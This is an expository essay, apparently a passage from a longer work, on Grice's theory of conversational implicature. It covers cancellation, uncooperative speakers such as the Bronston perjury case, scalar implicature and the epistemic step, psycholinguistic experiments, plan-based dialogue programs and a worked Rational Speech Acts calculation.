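The driver gets the first belief from the passer-by's reply, assuming it is truthful. He gets the next two from his own remark and the stationary car. Here the cooperative principle amounts to the desire to help, and item 5 is common knowledge about garages. If the reply was a sensible way of helping, the passer-by must believe item 6.

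None of this shows that the garage *is* open. Before he sets off with a can, the driver also needs a reason to think that the passer-by knows the area, and the maxims don't provide one.

Kasmirli points out that the passer-by doesn't flout anything. His reply is relevant as long as he believes item 6, so the driver can ascribe this belief to him instead of treating the reply as a breach. She contrasts this with a case where Ada asks whether Bea likes Ada's new outfit and Bea answers, "You shouldn't be allowed to buy clothes." Taken literally, Bea's remark is neither true nor relevant, and it becomes informative only when Ada supposes that Bea finds the outfit horrible.

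### If the passer-by is lying in wait, or just wrong

Item 6 no longer follows if the desire in item 4 is changed so that the passer-by wants to send the driver on a pointless walk. Someone with that aim would mention a garage only if he thought it was shut or had no petrol. If the driver doesn't suspect this, he should still reason as before, and he will reach a false conclusion. The passer-by hasn't said anything false, but he has still implicated that the garage may be open, because the definition requires only that the driver is to *presume* that the passer-by is cooperating.

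But if the driver saw the passer-by reading the "Closed" sign on the garage door five minutes ago, and sees him smirking now, he should stop ascribing to him the wish to help and the belief that the garage may be open. The driver should still think that the passer-by wants him to believe it may be open, but this won't help him find petrol.

In the next case, the passer-by means well but is wrong about the garage, which closed at noon. If the driver has seen the sign and has no reason to think that the passer-by has, he should keep every item on the list, including item 6. He should conclude that the passer-by believes the garage may be open, wanted to help, and is mistaken. The passer-by said something true but implicated something false, which Grice's theory allows.

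In both versions there really is a garage round the corner. When a hearer thinks that what the speaker *said* is false, she also has to consider whether he is flouting a maxim. In Grice's example of irony, X has betrayed one of A's secrets to a business rival, and A says, "X is a fine friend." A hearer who knows about the betrayal could explain this remark in three ways, each ascribing different attitudes to A.

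| Explanation | Does A believe that X is a fine friend? | Does A think the hearer knows what he believes about X? | What does A want the hearer to think? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Yes | Perhaps | X is a fine friend |
| Deception | No | No | X is a fine friend |
| Irony | No | Yes | X is a bad friend |

To tell a mistake from a deception, the hearer needs to know what A thinks of X, which probably depends on whether he has heard about the betrayal. To tell deception from irony, she needs to know what A thinks *she* knows about his opinion, because someone speaking ironically relies on her knowing what he really believes, which would defeat a lie. In Grice's explanation, too, everyone present can see that A doesn't believe what he has said, and A knows that they can see it. Unless the remark is pointless, he must be trying to get something else across, most obviously the opposite of what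 he said.

A hearer often has less information than this. If a stranger tells her that the last bus has gone when she can see it coming, she knows that he is wrong. But without some idea of what he has seen, she can't tell whether he is lying.

The beliefs in the table aren't always enough to work out what a speaker means, even when the hearer can identify them. A thief who has just watched the police's film of him stealing a bicycle may say, "I wasn't there." He knows that the police know he doesn't believe this, but he says it because he doesn't want to confess, not to be ironic. The police have to consider what he wants as well as what he thinks they know.

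### Taking an implicature back

A speaker can *cancel* an implicature without taking back what she said, as Barb would have done by adding that she might be able to leave early. The hearer then withdraws an attitude in the list above that he had ascribed to the speaker, or would have ascribed. If the passer-by adds "but I don't know whether it's open", the driver should think only that the passer-by considers it possible that the garage is open, not that he believes it is. If the passer-by adds "but it closed down last year", the driver has to drop all of item 6 and look for some other point to the remark, perhaps that the owner still lives there and keeps a can of petrol in the shed. In both cases, the driver still thinks that the passer-by believes there is a garage round the corner, because that is what he said.

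Grice himself explains cancelling in terms of the desire to cooperate. The hearer has to assume that the speaker is following the cooperative principle, so a speaker can cancel an implicature by adding something that shows he has opted out of it. If the passer-by says "There is a garage round the corner, but I'm not going to tell you whether it's open", the driver can infer very little about the garage from the fact that the passer-by mentioned it.

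Sometimes the context cancels an implicature without the speaker adding anything. This happens with what Grice calls *generalized* implicatures, which a form of words normally carries, as "some" carries "not all". If I say that X is meeting a woman this evening, you will normally gather that she isn't his wife, mother or sister. Grice's explanation is that people usually care whether somebody is closely connected with X, just as they care whether a hole is in their own roof or in someone else's. If I don't specify a connection, you will assume that I'm not in a position to. But "I have been sitting in a car all morning" usually doesn't suggest that the car was someone else's, and "I broke a finger yesterday" suggests that the finger was mine. Here the hearer just doesn't ascribe a belief that similar words would normally lead him to ascribe, and it would be a stretch to say that he *withdraws*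 one.

In a less obvious case, a hearer can stop attributing a desire to the speaker but still attribute the belief. When someone asks "Is Tom 65 or blind?" and is told "Tom is 65", the speaker may have implicated that Tom is 65 or blind. This follows logically from what she said, so she can't add that Tom is neither without contradicting herself. Neale thinks conversational implicatures can never follow logically from what the speaker says, because speakers can cancel them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, because the context can still cancel this implicature. If the question had been "How old is Tom?" and nobody was thinking about blindness, the same answer wouldn't have implicated that Tom is 65 or blind. The speaker would presumably still have believed this, but she wouldn't have been trying to convey it.

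### Too many things the speaker might think

The philosopher Wayne Davis objects that the maxims hardly ever single out one q. Under condition 2, the hearer *must* suppose that the speaker thinks q, but usually any of several suppositions would make the speaker cooperative. The passer-by might think that the garage is shut but has a telephone, or that a mechanic there sells petrol at the back door. Either belief would make his reply relevant.

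One of Grice's examples illustrates the problem. A asks B how their friend C is getting on in his new job at a bank. B says that C is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. Grice first says that B might mean that C is the sort of person to give in to temptation, or that C's colleagues are treacherous. A few pages later, he imagines a setting in which A reasons that B's remark can be relevant only if B thinks C is potentially dishonest. The setting would have to rule out the interpretation that C's colleagues are treacherous, but Grice doesn't say how.

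Grice anticipates this difficulty at the end of the paper. He says that where several explanations would restore cooperation, the speaker implicates that one or another of them holds, and that if the list is open-ended, the implicature is indeterminate, as many actual implicatures seem to be. That is plausible for metaphors, since someone who says "You are the cream in my coffee" doesn't have a single exact paraphrase in mind. It is much less plausible for the driver, who doesn't come away thinking that the garage either is open, has a telephone, or employs a mechanic with a sideline.

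A better reply is to weaken "must". If working out an implicature is an inference to the best explanation, the driver can consider the explanation involving the mechanic at the back door and reject it because it requires the passer-by to have an unusual belief. Condition 3 also counts against this explanation, since the passer-by couldn't expect a stranger to guess that belief.

I think this reply works, but it gives the maxims a smaller role. They help the driver see that the remark needs a further supposition, but he works out which one mostly from what he knows about garages and about people who stop to help. Allott says much the same about Grice's maxims in general, and adds that a hearer can't use them to decide what to conclude when they clash. In the French example, the vague answer shows that the speaker doesn't know which town the friend lives in, but only if the speaker has no reason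 to keep it secret.

### Witnesses and other uncooperative speakers

People also implicate things when they are on opposite sides. Kasmirli describes the case of Samuel Bronston, an American film producer whose company had failed. In 1966 a lawyer for its creditors, questioning him under oath, asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that the company had had one for about six months, in Zurich. This was true, but he had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The lawyer took the answer to mean that Bronston had never had a personal Swiss account, and moved on.

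A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and he lost his first appeal. In 1973 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Burger agreed that Bronston had implied something false, but held that perjury doesn't extend to what a witness merely implies. He also held that the questioner was responsible for challenging an unresponsive answer.

Bronston wasn't trying to give the lawyer the information he wanted, so it is hard to see what purpose they shared. Grice says that people can cooperate while their ultimate aims conflict. For example, two people may mend a car together, each planning to drive off in it and leave the other behind. But they both want the car to run, whereas the lawyer wanted to find out about Bronston's accounts and Bronston wanted to stop him. Grice could also reply that condition 1 requires only that the hearer is to presume cooperation. This explains how Bronston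 misled the lawyer, but not why anyone should presume that a hostile witness is cooperating.

In the 1970s the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher suggested that hearers need to assume only that the speaker is rational, not that she is cooperative. A rational speaker, in his sense, pursues her own ends, whatever they are, by means she thinks are effective and take little effort. Bronston wanted to hide his account without lying under oath. Mentioning the company's account was a good way to do both, so long as he expected the lawyer to draw the wrong conclusion. This explains his implicature without assuming that he and the lawyer shared a purpose. Kasher's view is also close to that of Grice, who remarked that a speaker who is irrelevant or obscure has mainly let *himself* down.

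The drawback of Kasher's proposal is that rationality alone predicts very little, because it leaves open what the speaker wants. If the lawyer had assumed only that Bronston was rational, he might have noticed that a man with a secret account would give the same answer. He reached his conclusion by also assuming that Bronston wanted to answer the question. So Kasher seems right that rationality is the more basic assumption, but hearers still need a hypothesis about what the speaker wants. Cooperation is a good hypothesis to start with, but a hearer who has evidence against it, as this lawyer did, should give it up.

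### Implicatures that nobody meant

Saul argues that Grice's definition entails neither that a speaker means everything she implicates nor that she either says or implicates each thing she means.

In one of her examples, a referee likes a student called Roland, who is a terrible philosopher, and wants him to get a philosophy job. The referee isn't willing to lie, so she writes a long letter about the courses he has taken and taught and the topics he has written on, but doesn't evaluate his work. She knows the committee could work out that this makes sense only if she thinks he is a poor philosopher. She is counting on them to read hastily, be impressed by the detail, and hire him. The three conditions hold, so according to the definition she has implicated that Roland isn't a good philosopher. But she doesn't *mean* this, since she wants them to believe the opposite.

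The reverse can also happen. Another student, Fred, is a bad philosopher and a petty thief, and the referee writes only that he is a good typist, expecting a committee of philosophers to take the hint. She doesn't know that he has applied for a job as a typist. She means that they shouldn't hire him, but her readers don't need to suppose that she thinks so, because his typing is exactly what they want to know about. Saul calls what the referee tried to implicate an *utterer-implicature*. Barb's remark about the rota is probably another example, in the version where she wrongly thinks that Alan knows about it.

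Grice's defenders have some replies to the Roland case. Neale cites a 1961 paper in which Grice suggests in passing that speakers must mean what they implicate. But Grice left that section out of his collected papers, explaining that his view there was substantially the same as in his later work, and Saul reasonably concludes that this doesn't settle what he thought. Another reply is that the definition only specifies when something a speaker "has implicated" counts as a *conversational* implicature, and perhaps she has to mean it to have implicated it at all.

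Saul objects that if implicating something were just meaning it without saying it, slips of the tongue would produce implicatures. An English speaker who wants to say in Spanish that she is embarrassed may say "Estoy embarazado", which is about being pregnant. It would be odd to say she has implicated that she is embarrassed. But Grice's defenders could hold that meaning something is necessary for implicating it, though not sufficient. The last steps of Grice's working-out pattern suggest this, because they require the speaker to intend the hearer to think q, or at least to be willing to let him think it. Roland's referee isn't willing to let the hearer think q. But people can be willing to let someone think something without meaning it, so the pattern doesn't guarantee that speakers mean everything they implicate.

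Davis would drop the conditions about the audience from the definition of conversational implicature. He holds that to imply something is to have certain intentions, and that a speaker's intentions can't depend on what anyone else presumes. Saul describes Davis's example, in which Carl says he feels sick and Diane replies that a flying saucer is nearby. On Davis's view, Diane may well have implicated that Carl could get help from the doctors on board, even though Carl can't see what her remark has to do with him.

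Saul finds this hard to accept. She thinks that speakers don't have complete authority over what they implicate, any more than over what they say, and that to implicate something a speaker has to make it available to the audience. The audience may still miss it. Suppose a referee recommends a weak philosophy student purely for her rock-climbing. The committee may realise that he thinks she is a poor philosopher but assume that he was trying to fool them. Saul says that he has still implicated that she is a poor philosopher, and that the committee *should* have recognised that he expected them to work it out. Other theorists go further and treat implicature as mainly a matter of such norms.

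## What leaving something unsaid shows about a speaker's beliefs

The vague answer about the friend in the South of France implicates that the speaker doesn't know the town. But if a teacher who has just marked an exam tells a colleague "Some of the students passed", the colleague will normally conclude that some of them failed, not that she doesn't know whether they all passed. Both speakers gave less information than they might have, but the hearers draw different conclusions because they assume different things about what the speaker knows.

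The inference from "some" to "not all" is called a *scalar implicature* because words like "some", "most" and "all" are thought to form a scale from weaker to stronger. The teacher's sentence would still be true if everyone had passed, and she could add "in fact, they all did" without contradicting herself. The colleague infers "not all" because the teacher didn't use the stronger word.

### Two stages

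Write B(p) for "the teacher believes that p", and *all* for the proposition that all of the students passed. The colleague can reason like this:

1. She said that some of the students passed, and didn't say that all of them did.
2. If B(*all*), she would have wanted to say so, and would have.
3. So ¬B(*all*): she doesn't believe that all of them passed.
4. B(*all*) or B(¬*all*): she has a view one way or the other.
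5. So B(¬*all*): she believes that not all of them passed.

The move from line 3 to line 5 is the *epistemic step*, which linguists such as Uli Sauerland (2004) and Bart Geurts (2010) distinguish from the reasoning before it. Geurts calls line 4 the *competence assumption*. This assumption is easy to overlook because English speakers often say "I don't believe they all passed" when they mean "I believe they didn't all pass". But the two are different, since someone who hasn't looked at a tossed coin believes neither that it landed heads nor that it didn't.

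"Believes" has to be read rather strictly here, because a teacher may have a hunch that everyone passed and still not say so for lack of evidence. Chemla and Singh allow for this by having the hearer conclude only that the speaker wasn't in a position to make the stronger claim. Line 5 also concerns only the teacher's beliefs. If the colleague assumes that she *knows* whether all of the students passed, he can conclude that not all of them did. If he assumes only that she has an opinion, he can conclude only that she believes not all of them passed.

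Line 2 contains a desire as well as a belief. Breheny, Ferguson and Katsos (2013), in *Taking the Epistemic Step*, set out a similar derivation, in which hearers expect a speaker to give as much relevant information as her knowledge and *preferences* allow. Believing that everyone passed wouldn't make the teacher say so unless she also wanted her colleague to know. The colleague is therefore in the same position as the observer who sees Barb pick up an umbrella. He has to assume something about what the teacher wants before he can infer what she believes from her choice of words.

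He also has to assume that her alternative to "some" was "all". "Some but not all of the students passed" is also stronger than "some", and she didn't say that either. If he reasoned the same way from this omission, he would conclude that she doesn't believe some but not all passed. Together with line 3, that would mean she has no view on whether all passed. Linguists call this the *symmetry problem*. One answer is that "all" is a short and obvious replacement for "some", whereas "some but not all" takes more effort to say, so the hearer can infer less from its omission.

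A question can remove this difference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred asks Gina if she knows whether all athletes smoke, and she replies, "Some athletes smoke." She would normally implicate that she doesn't know, because Fred's question made "yes, they all do" and "no, not all of them" equally easy answers and she gave neither.

### Half the results, or a reason to keep quiet

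Suppose the colleague knows that the teacher has marked only half of the exams. He can no longer rely on line 4, so he shouldn't take the epistemic step. Line 3 still holds, but he already knew it, because she can't be in a position to say "all" until she has marked the rest. He also shouldn't conclude that she has no view on whether everyone passed. She may have found a fail, which would show that not everyone did, or she may have seen only passes so far.

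Now suppose she has marked every exam, but the school doesn't let teachers reveal full results until Friday. She might say "some" even if everyone had passed. The colleague can be sure she has a view, but he can't rely on line 2, so he can't even reach line 3. Ignorance would block only the epistemic step, but a reason to hold back undermines the inference earlier, because her silence about "all" is no longer evidence about her beliefs.

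People seem to take a speaker's aims into account. *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures* (Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous, 2025) cites a study by Dulcinati (2018) in which people playing a game drew more implicatures from a virtual partner presented as a cooperator than from one presented as a competitor. It also cites work by Mazzarella and colleagues (2018) showing that whether people think the speaker is being polite matters too. A teacher who tells a student "some of your answers were wrong" may say "some" just to be polite.

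### Experiments on what the speaker knows

Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, tested whether readers consider a speaker's knowledge while they are still reading her sentence. Participants read passages word by word at their own pace. In one passage, the narrator says that she either "meticulously compiled" or "skimmed" an investment report. She continues, "Some of the real estate investments lost money. The rest were successful". A narrator who compiled the report should know whether all of the investments lost money, but one who skimmed it may not.

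Duff (2023) describes the results in *On the Timing of Decisions About Meaning During Incremental Comprehension*. When the narrator had compiled the report, people read "some" and the next three words roughly 20 milliseconds more slowly, and then read "the rest" faster. "The rest" refers to the investments that didn't lose money, and a reader who has already thought of "not all" has that group in mind. When the passage had "only some" instead, the narrator's knowledge had no comparable effect, as one would expect, because "only" states outright that not all the investments lost money.

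Bergen and Grodner attributed the slowdown at "some" to working out "not all", but that now looks doubtful. Politzer-Ahles and Fiorentino (2013) found no such slowdown in *The Realization of Scalar Inferences*, and Duff describes two other studies that didn't find one. These three studies varied the relevance of "all" or the grammar of the sentence, not the speaker's knowledge, so they aren't direct replications. But all three found that people read "the rest" faster when the context supported "not all", so this effect is more reliable than the slowdown.

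Even so, reading "the rest" faster may not show that people have attributed a belief to the narrator. In another version of the passage, she went on to say that in fact all of the investments had lost money. Readers who had already concluded "not all" should have slowed down here, and more so when she had compiled the report, but Bergen and Grodner found no effect of her knowledge. Duff suggests that readers treat "not all" as a possibility, which helps them with "the rest", but don't commit to it until they have to.

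Duff (2023) also extended the experiment, but some of the effects on later words didn't replicate, and he found only weak evidence that context affected whether readers drew the inference or had to cancel it. He then tried the Maze task, in which readers choose at each step between a word that continues the sentence and one that doesn't. The results were tidier but didn't depend on context. So the reading-time evidence that people track what a speaker knows as they read each word is rather fragile.

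Breheny and colleagues tracked eye movements to study an implicature that doesn't depend on the word "some". Each of 40 participants from the University of Cambridge sat at a monitor and listened to a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters, describe short videos. In one video, a woman puts a spoon into box A, a spoon into box B, and then a fork into one of the boxes, say box A. The partner might begin, "The woman put a spoon into box B", before describing the spoon and fork in box A. When the partner reaches "a spoon into", a listener can already guess that "box B" will come next, because the partner would have mentioned the fork if she had been describing box A.

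This guess relies on the same two stages. The listener assumes that the partner would have mentioned anything else she knew to be in the box, and that she knows everything that went in. On some trials, the experimenters removed the second assumption by covering the partner's screen before the fork went in, and the participant knew this. The partner would then say, "The woman put a spoon into box B and a spoon into box A", so the participant could no longer tell from "a spoon into" which box she would name next.

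An eye tracker recorded where participants looked while they listened. The measure was ln(*P*(target)/*P*(other)), where *P*(target) is the probability of looking at the box that the partner was about to name and *P*(other) is the probability of looking at the other one. It is zero when people look at both equally and positive when they favour the target. Breheny and colleagues report that participants worked out the implicature before the partner had finished speaking, and that whether they did so depended on what she had seen. The participants always saw the whole video, so they knew that box B held only a spoon. If they had relied on their own knowledge instead of hers, covering her screen should have made no difference.

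There is reason for caution. Huang and Snedeker (2017) found that although scalar inferences are often slow, people can quickly narrow down what a speaker is referring to when they can formulate descriptions of the possible referents beforehand. Breheny and colleagues' participants had just watched the video, so they could have prepared a description too. To predict the partner's description, they would still have had to think about what she had seen. But then they would have been reasoning from her knowledge to her words, whereas the colleague reasons from the teacher's words to her beliefs.

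The other reason comes from *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real time language comprehension* (Barr et al., 2025), which reports two eye-tracking experiments with phrases like "the small candle". Listeners identified the right object early only when both their own view and the speaker's view allowed it. When the two conflicted, listeners looked at the right object less and responded more slowly. Covering the partner's screen also creates a conflict between what she knows and what the listener knows, so some of the difference that Breheny and colleagues found may come from the difficulty of handling two perspectives, not from a judgement that the partner is ignorant. Barr et al. tested adjectives, though, and it isn't clear how far their result carries over.

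Porrini and colleagues raised a different objection, that earlier experiments may have forced people to think about the speaker's mind when they normally wouldn't, by contrasting two kinds of speaker. Their own task didn't require participants to think about the speaker. Participants had to pick the winning card from a description such as "some of the symbols are stars". One card was face up and showed only stars, and the other was covered. Someone who took "some" to mean "not all" should pick the covered card.

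The analysis of the first experiment included 195 people. Of these, 95 believed they were playing with a cooperative and knowledgeable partner, whose responses were pre-programmed, and 100 had no partner. Those who believed they had a partner drew more implicatures, which supports the idea that hearers reason about a speaker even when the task doesn't require it. But the supposed partner was both cooperative and knowledgeable, so the comparison can't show how much each quality contributed. It also can't show whether having any partner at all would make people read the descriptions more carefully.

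### A silent "only"

Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector explain "not all" without the epistemic step. They hold that a sentence can contain an unpronounced operator, often written *exh* (for "exhaustive"), which works much like "only". It adds that the relevant stronger alternatives are false:

*exh*(some passed) = some passed, and it is not the case that all passed.

On this view the teacher's sentence is ambiguous. If it contains *exh*, it means some but not all of the students passed. A colleague who thinks she is sincere can infer B(¬*all*) immediately, just as he could if she had said "only some".

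The main evidence for the operator comes from sentences in which the clause containing "some" is part of a larger sentence, such as "Either some of the students passed or all of them did." People usually avoid "or" when one side entails the other, which is why "She lives in Paris or in France" sounds odd. "All of them passed" entails "some of them passed", so the first sentence should sound odd too, but it doesn't. Putting *exh* in the first half explains this, because that half then means "some but not all", which doesn't overlap with "all". A Gricean can't easily give the same explanation, because Grice defines an implicature as arising from somebody's saying something, and the speaker hasn't asserted the first half by itself.

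A Gricean can explain some of these embedded cases by reasoning about the whole sentence. If Barb says "Alan believes that some of the students passed", hearers may take her to mean that he believes not all of them did. They can infer that Alan doesn't believe that all of them passed, since Barb would otherwise have said so. If they also assume that Alan has a view on whether all of them passed, they can apply the epistemic step to him instead of the speaker and infer that he believes not all did.

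The sentence with "or" is harder to explain this way. A Gricean could say that the contrast with "all" makes it obvious that the speaker is using "some" in a narrower sense, much as someone who says "It isn't warm, it's hot" is using "warm" to exclude "hot". This is plausible, but a Gricean who says it concedes that hearers can adjust the meaning of part of a sentence before they reason about the whole.

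Other embedded sentences fit the Gricean view better. "If some of the students pass, the school will get its grant" doesn't normally suggest that the school will lose the grant if they all pass. A Gricean would expect this, because replacing "some" with "all" makes the sentence *weaker*. A school that gets the grant if some students pass will also get it if they all do. The speaker hasn't held back a stronger claim, so the hearer has no omission to explain. Those who believe in *exh* can say that hearers avoid inserting it where it would weaken the sentence, but this requires an extra rule.

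### What each view predicts about an ignorant speaker

On both views, a hearer who knows that the teacher has marked only half of the exams shouldn't simply conclude that not all of the students passed. On the Gricean view, he can't take the epistemic step. On the grammatical view, he has to decide whether her sentence contains *exh*. If it does, she has claimed something she may have no evidence for, so if he thinks she is honest, he has a reason to interpret it without *exh*. Duff, citing Chemla and Singh, points out that the grammatical view still requires hearers to reason about context to choose between the two interpretations. Duff sees nothing in the experiments on how people process "some" that directly favours either view.

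Breheny and colleagues' result counts against a cruder theory, on which hearers add "and nothing else" whenever the alternatives are prominent enough, whatever the speaker knows. It is compatible with a version of the grammatical view on which hearers use the speaker's knowledge to decide whether the silent operator is there. This version also explains why a narrator's knowledge matters for "some" but not for "only some", since nobody has to guess whether a spoken "only" is present.

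The views differ in how they explain what else the hearer learns. A Gricean gets "she isn't in a position to say that all of them passed" from the same reasoning that produces "not all". Without *exh*, the teacher's sentence means only that some of the students passed, so the grammatical view needs something more to explain why a hearer would conclude that she doesn't know about the rest. Most of its defenders can borrow Grice's reasoning, but then they have two ways of getting from "some" to a conclusion about her beliefs.

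The Gricean and grammatical views also differ about a speaker whose knowledge is unknown. On the Gricean derivation, the colleague needs some reason to think the teacher has a view before he can conclude that she believes not all of the students passed. On the grammatical view, he could decide from her intonation, or from the way the conversation is going, that her sentence contains *exh*, and then infer that she must have seen enough results to know. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) replace the all-or-nothing competence assumption with probabilities, which would let a Gricean hearer also revise his opinion of what the teacher knows.

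## Computer models that infer a speaker's beliefs and goals

Programs that carry out something like Grice's reasoning predate Goodman and Stuhlmüller's probabilistic model. Philip Cohen, James Allen and Raymond Perrault designed some in the late 1970s, mostly for the information desk at a railway station. Their paper *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* discusses an exchange in which a passenger asks when the next train to Montreal leaves, and the clerk answers, "At 6:15 at Gate 7." The passenger didn't ask about the gate, but the clerk has guessed that she wants to catch the train and therefore needs to know where it leaves from.

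### Talking as part of a plan

Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, borrowed a method that computer scientists already used for planning physical actions. The programmer describes each action by its *preconditions*, which must hold before anyone can do it, and its *effects*. The program starts from a goal and looks for an action that would achieve it. Any precondition that doesn't hold yet becomes a new goal, and the program repeats this until it reaches actions it can carry out straight away. Cohen and Perrault treated informing and requesting as actions of this kind, whose preconditions and effects are mostly beliefs and desires. In slightly simplified form:

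| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | The speaker believes p and wants to inform the hearer of it | The hearer believes that the speaker believes p |
| Request | The speaker believes that the hearer can do A, and that he believes he can; she also wants to make the request | The hearer believes that the speaker wants him to do A |

Suppose a speaker in Cohen and Perrault's model wants John to leave the room. John can walk out, but he has to want to. On their admittedly crude account, he will want to if he believes that the speaker wants him to. The speaker can produce that belief with a request, or by saying "I want you to leave", which informs John of a desire. If John already wants to leave, the program stops before it plans a request. The philosopher John Searle had listed this as a special condition on requests, that it mustn't be obvious that the hearer will do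 the thing anyway. Cohen and Perrault don't need a separate rule for this, because their program doesn't plan to bring about what is already true.

On this definition, informing someone of p only requires getting him to believe that the speaker believes p, which is close to what Grice proposed in the late 1960s to deal with the student in the exam. Convincing him of p is a further step, which Cohen and Perrault again model crudely by assuming that he believes p as soon as he thinks the speaker does. They point out the odd result that a speaker can lie to someone, see that he believes her, and then come to believe her own lie because he does.

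Questions are requests to inform, and they require some care about what the questioner believes. If I ask you where the key is, I must think that you know where it is. It isn't enough that you believe it is *somewhere*, and I can't be thinking of a particular place that you believe it is in, or I wouldn't need to ask. Writing B for "believes", I need the middle one of these:

- B(I, B(you, there is some *x* such that the key is at *x*))
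- B(I, there is some *x* such that B(you, the key is at *x*))
- there is some *x* such that B(I, B(you, the key is at *x*))

Cohen's program, OSCAR, could plan questions because it distinguished between these. It could also store mutual belief, which is an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, in a finite data structure that loops back on itself.

### From the question back to the goal

A hearer has to run the planning backwards. Allen and Perrault, in *Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts*, work through a passenger's question, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?", and the clerk's reply, "Yes, at 3:15." The clerk infers, in turn:

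1. The passenger wants to know whether I know the departure time.
2. So she probably wants me to know it.
3. My knowing it is a precondition of my telling her, so she probably wants me to tell her.
4. The effect of my telling her would be that she knows it, so that is probably what she wants.

None of these steps is certain. Someone who wants to know whether p may hope that it is false. Allen and Perrault therefore give the program rules for rating the possible plans. One rule lowers the rating of any plan in which a person acts to bring about something she thinks is already true. This stops the clerk from settling on step 1 when the passenger obviously knows that clerks have timetables. But a parent leaving a child at the station may ask "Do you know when the train leaves?" and want only a yes.

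The clerk could go through all four steps just to be helpful, without supposing that the passenger meant him to. Or he could think she intended him to reason this way, in which case she has asked him for the time indirectly. Allen and Perrault's program about trains has a second set of rules for this case, and each step in them begins with what the passenger wants the clerk to recognise. The clerk's reply might be the same in both cases, but the difference shows when he can't give the time. A yes or no will do if she asked only whether he knows it, but he owes her an explanation if she was asking for the time. This is Grice's distinction between what a hearer finds out and what a speaker means.

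Perrault and his colleagues give an example similar to Grice's garage. When somebody asks where the nearest service station is, a helpful person who works out that the questioner wants to use it may reply "It's closed". Replying only "Two blocks east" would be misleading, because people look for obstacles in each other's plans and expect others to do the same, so the driver would assume that there were none worth mentioning. Perrault and his colleagues conclude from this that a hearer may take any inference he can draw from shared knowledge to be one the speaker intended. This conclusion is too broad, because Alan and Barb both know that she is paid for working, so he can infer that she will earn some money this evening, but she didn't mean that.

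Sometimes the clerk can't tell which plan the speaker most likely has. "When is the Windsor train?" could come from someone travelling to Windsor or from someone meeting a train from there. The clerk asks, "The train to Windsor?", and continues once the speaker says yes.

All this depends on the topic being fixed and both people cooperating on one task. Perrault and colleagues end with a case they don't know how to handle, in which a secretary tells a shady businessman that the tax authorities are on the phone and he says, "I'm not here."

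### When a shorter answer would have done

In the 1990s Mark Lee, of the University of Sheffield, used plans to explain implicature without a cooperative principle. Like Kasher, he assumed only that speakers are rational and so achieve their goals with as little effort as they can. If a hearer can think of an easier way to achieve the goal he has ascribed to the speaker, she must have a further goal.

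In his example, a computer novice asks an expert, "Can I switch off the computer now?", and the expert says, "You will damage the hard drive." The novice can work out that this means no, given that experts don't want people to damage hard drives. But "no" would have told him so in fewer steps. He therefore looks for a second goal that "no" wouldn't achieve, and that would make the expert's reply the most efficient way to achieve both. One such goal could be to teach him something about computers.

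The speaker may instead be avoiding a consequence of the short answer. If someone smells burning and asks whether you have checked the cakes in the oven, you might say "I was watching the water boiling in the pan" to avoid saying no. Bronston's reply about his company's account was also a strange way to answer a question about his own. If the lawyer had compared it with a simple "no", he might have wondered why Bronston didn't say that.

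Barb may have replied as she did because she had the extra goal of giving Alan her excuse, or because she wanted to avoid the impression that she dislikes Paul. Comparing the effort that different replies take gives Alan reason to look for a further explanation, but he can't use it to decide between these two.

Lee's account also misses a large class of implicatures. Lee measures effort by the number of steps in the plan, and a teacher who says "some" when she could have said "all" hasn't saved or wasted a step. To explain why she passed up a more informative word that took no more effort, the hearer needs a measure of how much each word would have told him.

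### The Rational Speech Acts model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published the basic version of the *Rational Speech Acts* model in 2012 for simple games in which one player identifies an object from another's description. It has three equations. The first describes an imaginary *literal listener*, who hears an utterance *u*, takes it to be true and infers nothing further from the speaker's choice of it. The second describes a speaker who wants that listener to know which possible situation, or *world* *w*, is the actual one. The third describes a *pragmatic listener*, who hears *u* and asks in which worlds such a speaker would have been likely to say it.

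L₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ T(*u*, *w*) × P(*w*)

S₁(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(*w* | *u*) − C(*u*)))

L₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *w*) × P(*w*)

P(*w*) is the probability of world *w* before anyone speaks, and T(*u*, *w*) is 1 if utterance *u* is true in that world and 0 if it is false. C(*u*) is the cost of the utterance, for example its length. The number α, often called the speaker's rationality, sets how reliably she picks the best utterance. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for every option and divide each result by the total to make them add up to 1.

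In the second equation, *w*, the world the speaker thinks she is in, represents her belief. The expression in the outer brackets is her *utility*, which represents her desire and increases with the probability the literal listener would give to that world. The third equation represents Alan's kind of reasoning, from what someone said to what she must have believed if she had that desire.

In the teacher example, either all of the students passed or some but not all did, and the colleague thinks these equally likely. The teacher can say "some" or "all". Both words have zero cost, and α is 1.

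The literal listener gives each world a probability of 1/2 when he hears "some", because it is true in both. When he hears "all", he gives a probability of 1 to the only world where it is true.

When α is 1 and words have no cost, exp(ln L₀) equals L₀, so the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would give to the true world after hearing it.

- If all passed, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 1. The total is 3/2, so she says "some" with probability (1/2) ÷ (3/2) = 1/3 and "all" with probability 2/3.
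- If not all passed, "some" scores 1/2 and "all" scores 0, so she says "some" with probability 1.

**The pragmatic listener.** He has heard "some".

- All passed: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
- Not all passed: 1 × 1/2 = 1/2.
- The total is 2/3, so the probability that not all passed is (1/2) ÷ (2/3) = 3/4.

Schwarz's *RSA models of scalar implicature* also includes the word "none" and a world in which nobody passed. With the settings used here, these additions change nothing, because "some" is false in that world.

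Hearing "some" raises the probability of "not all" from 1/2 to 3/4. The increase is limited because this speaker is rather careless and says "some" a third of the time even when "all" would be better. The same calculation gives 5/6 with α at 2 and 17/18 with α at 4. As α grows, the pragmatic listener approaches Grice's hearer, who simply concludes that not all of them passed.

### Ignorant speakers and secretive ones

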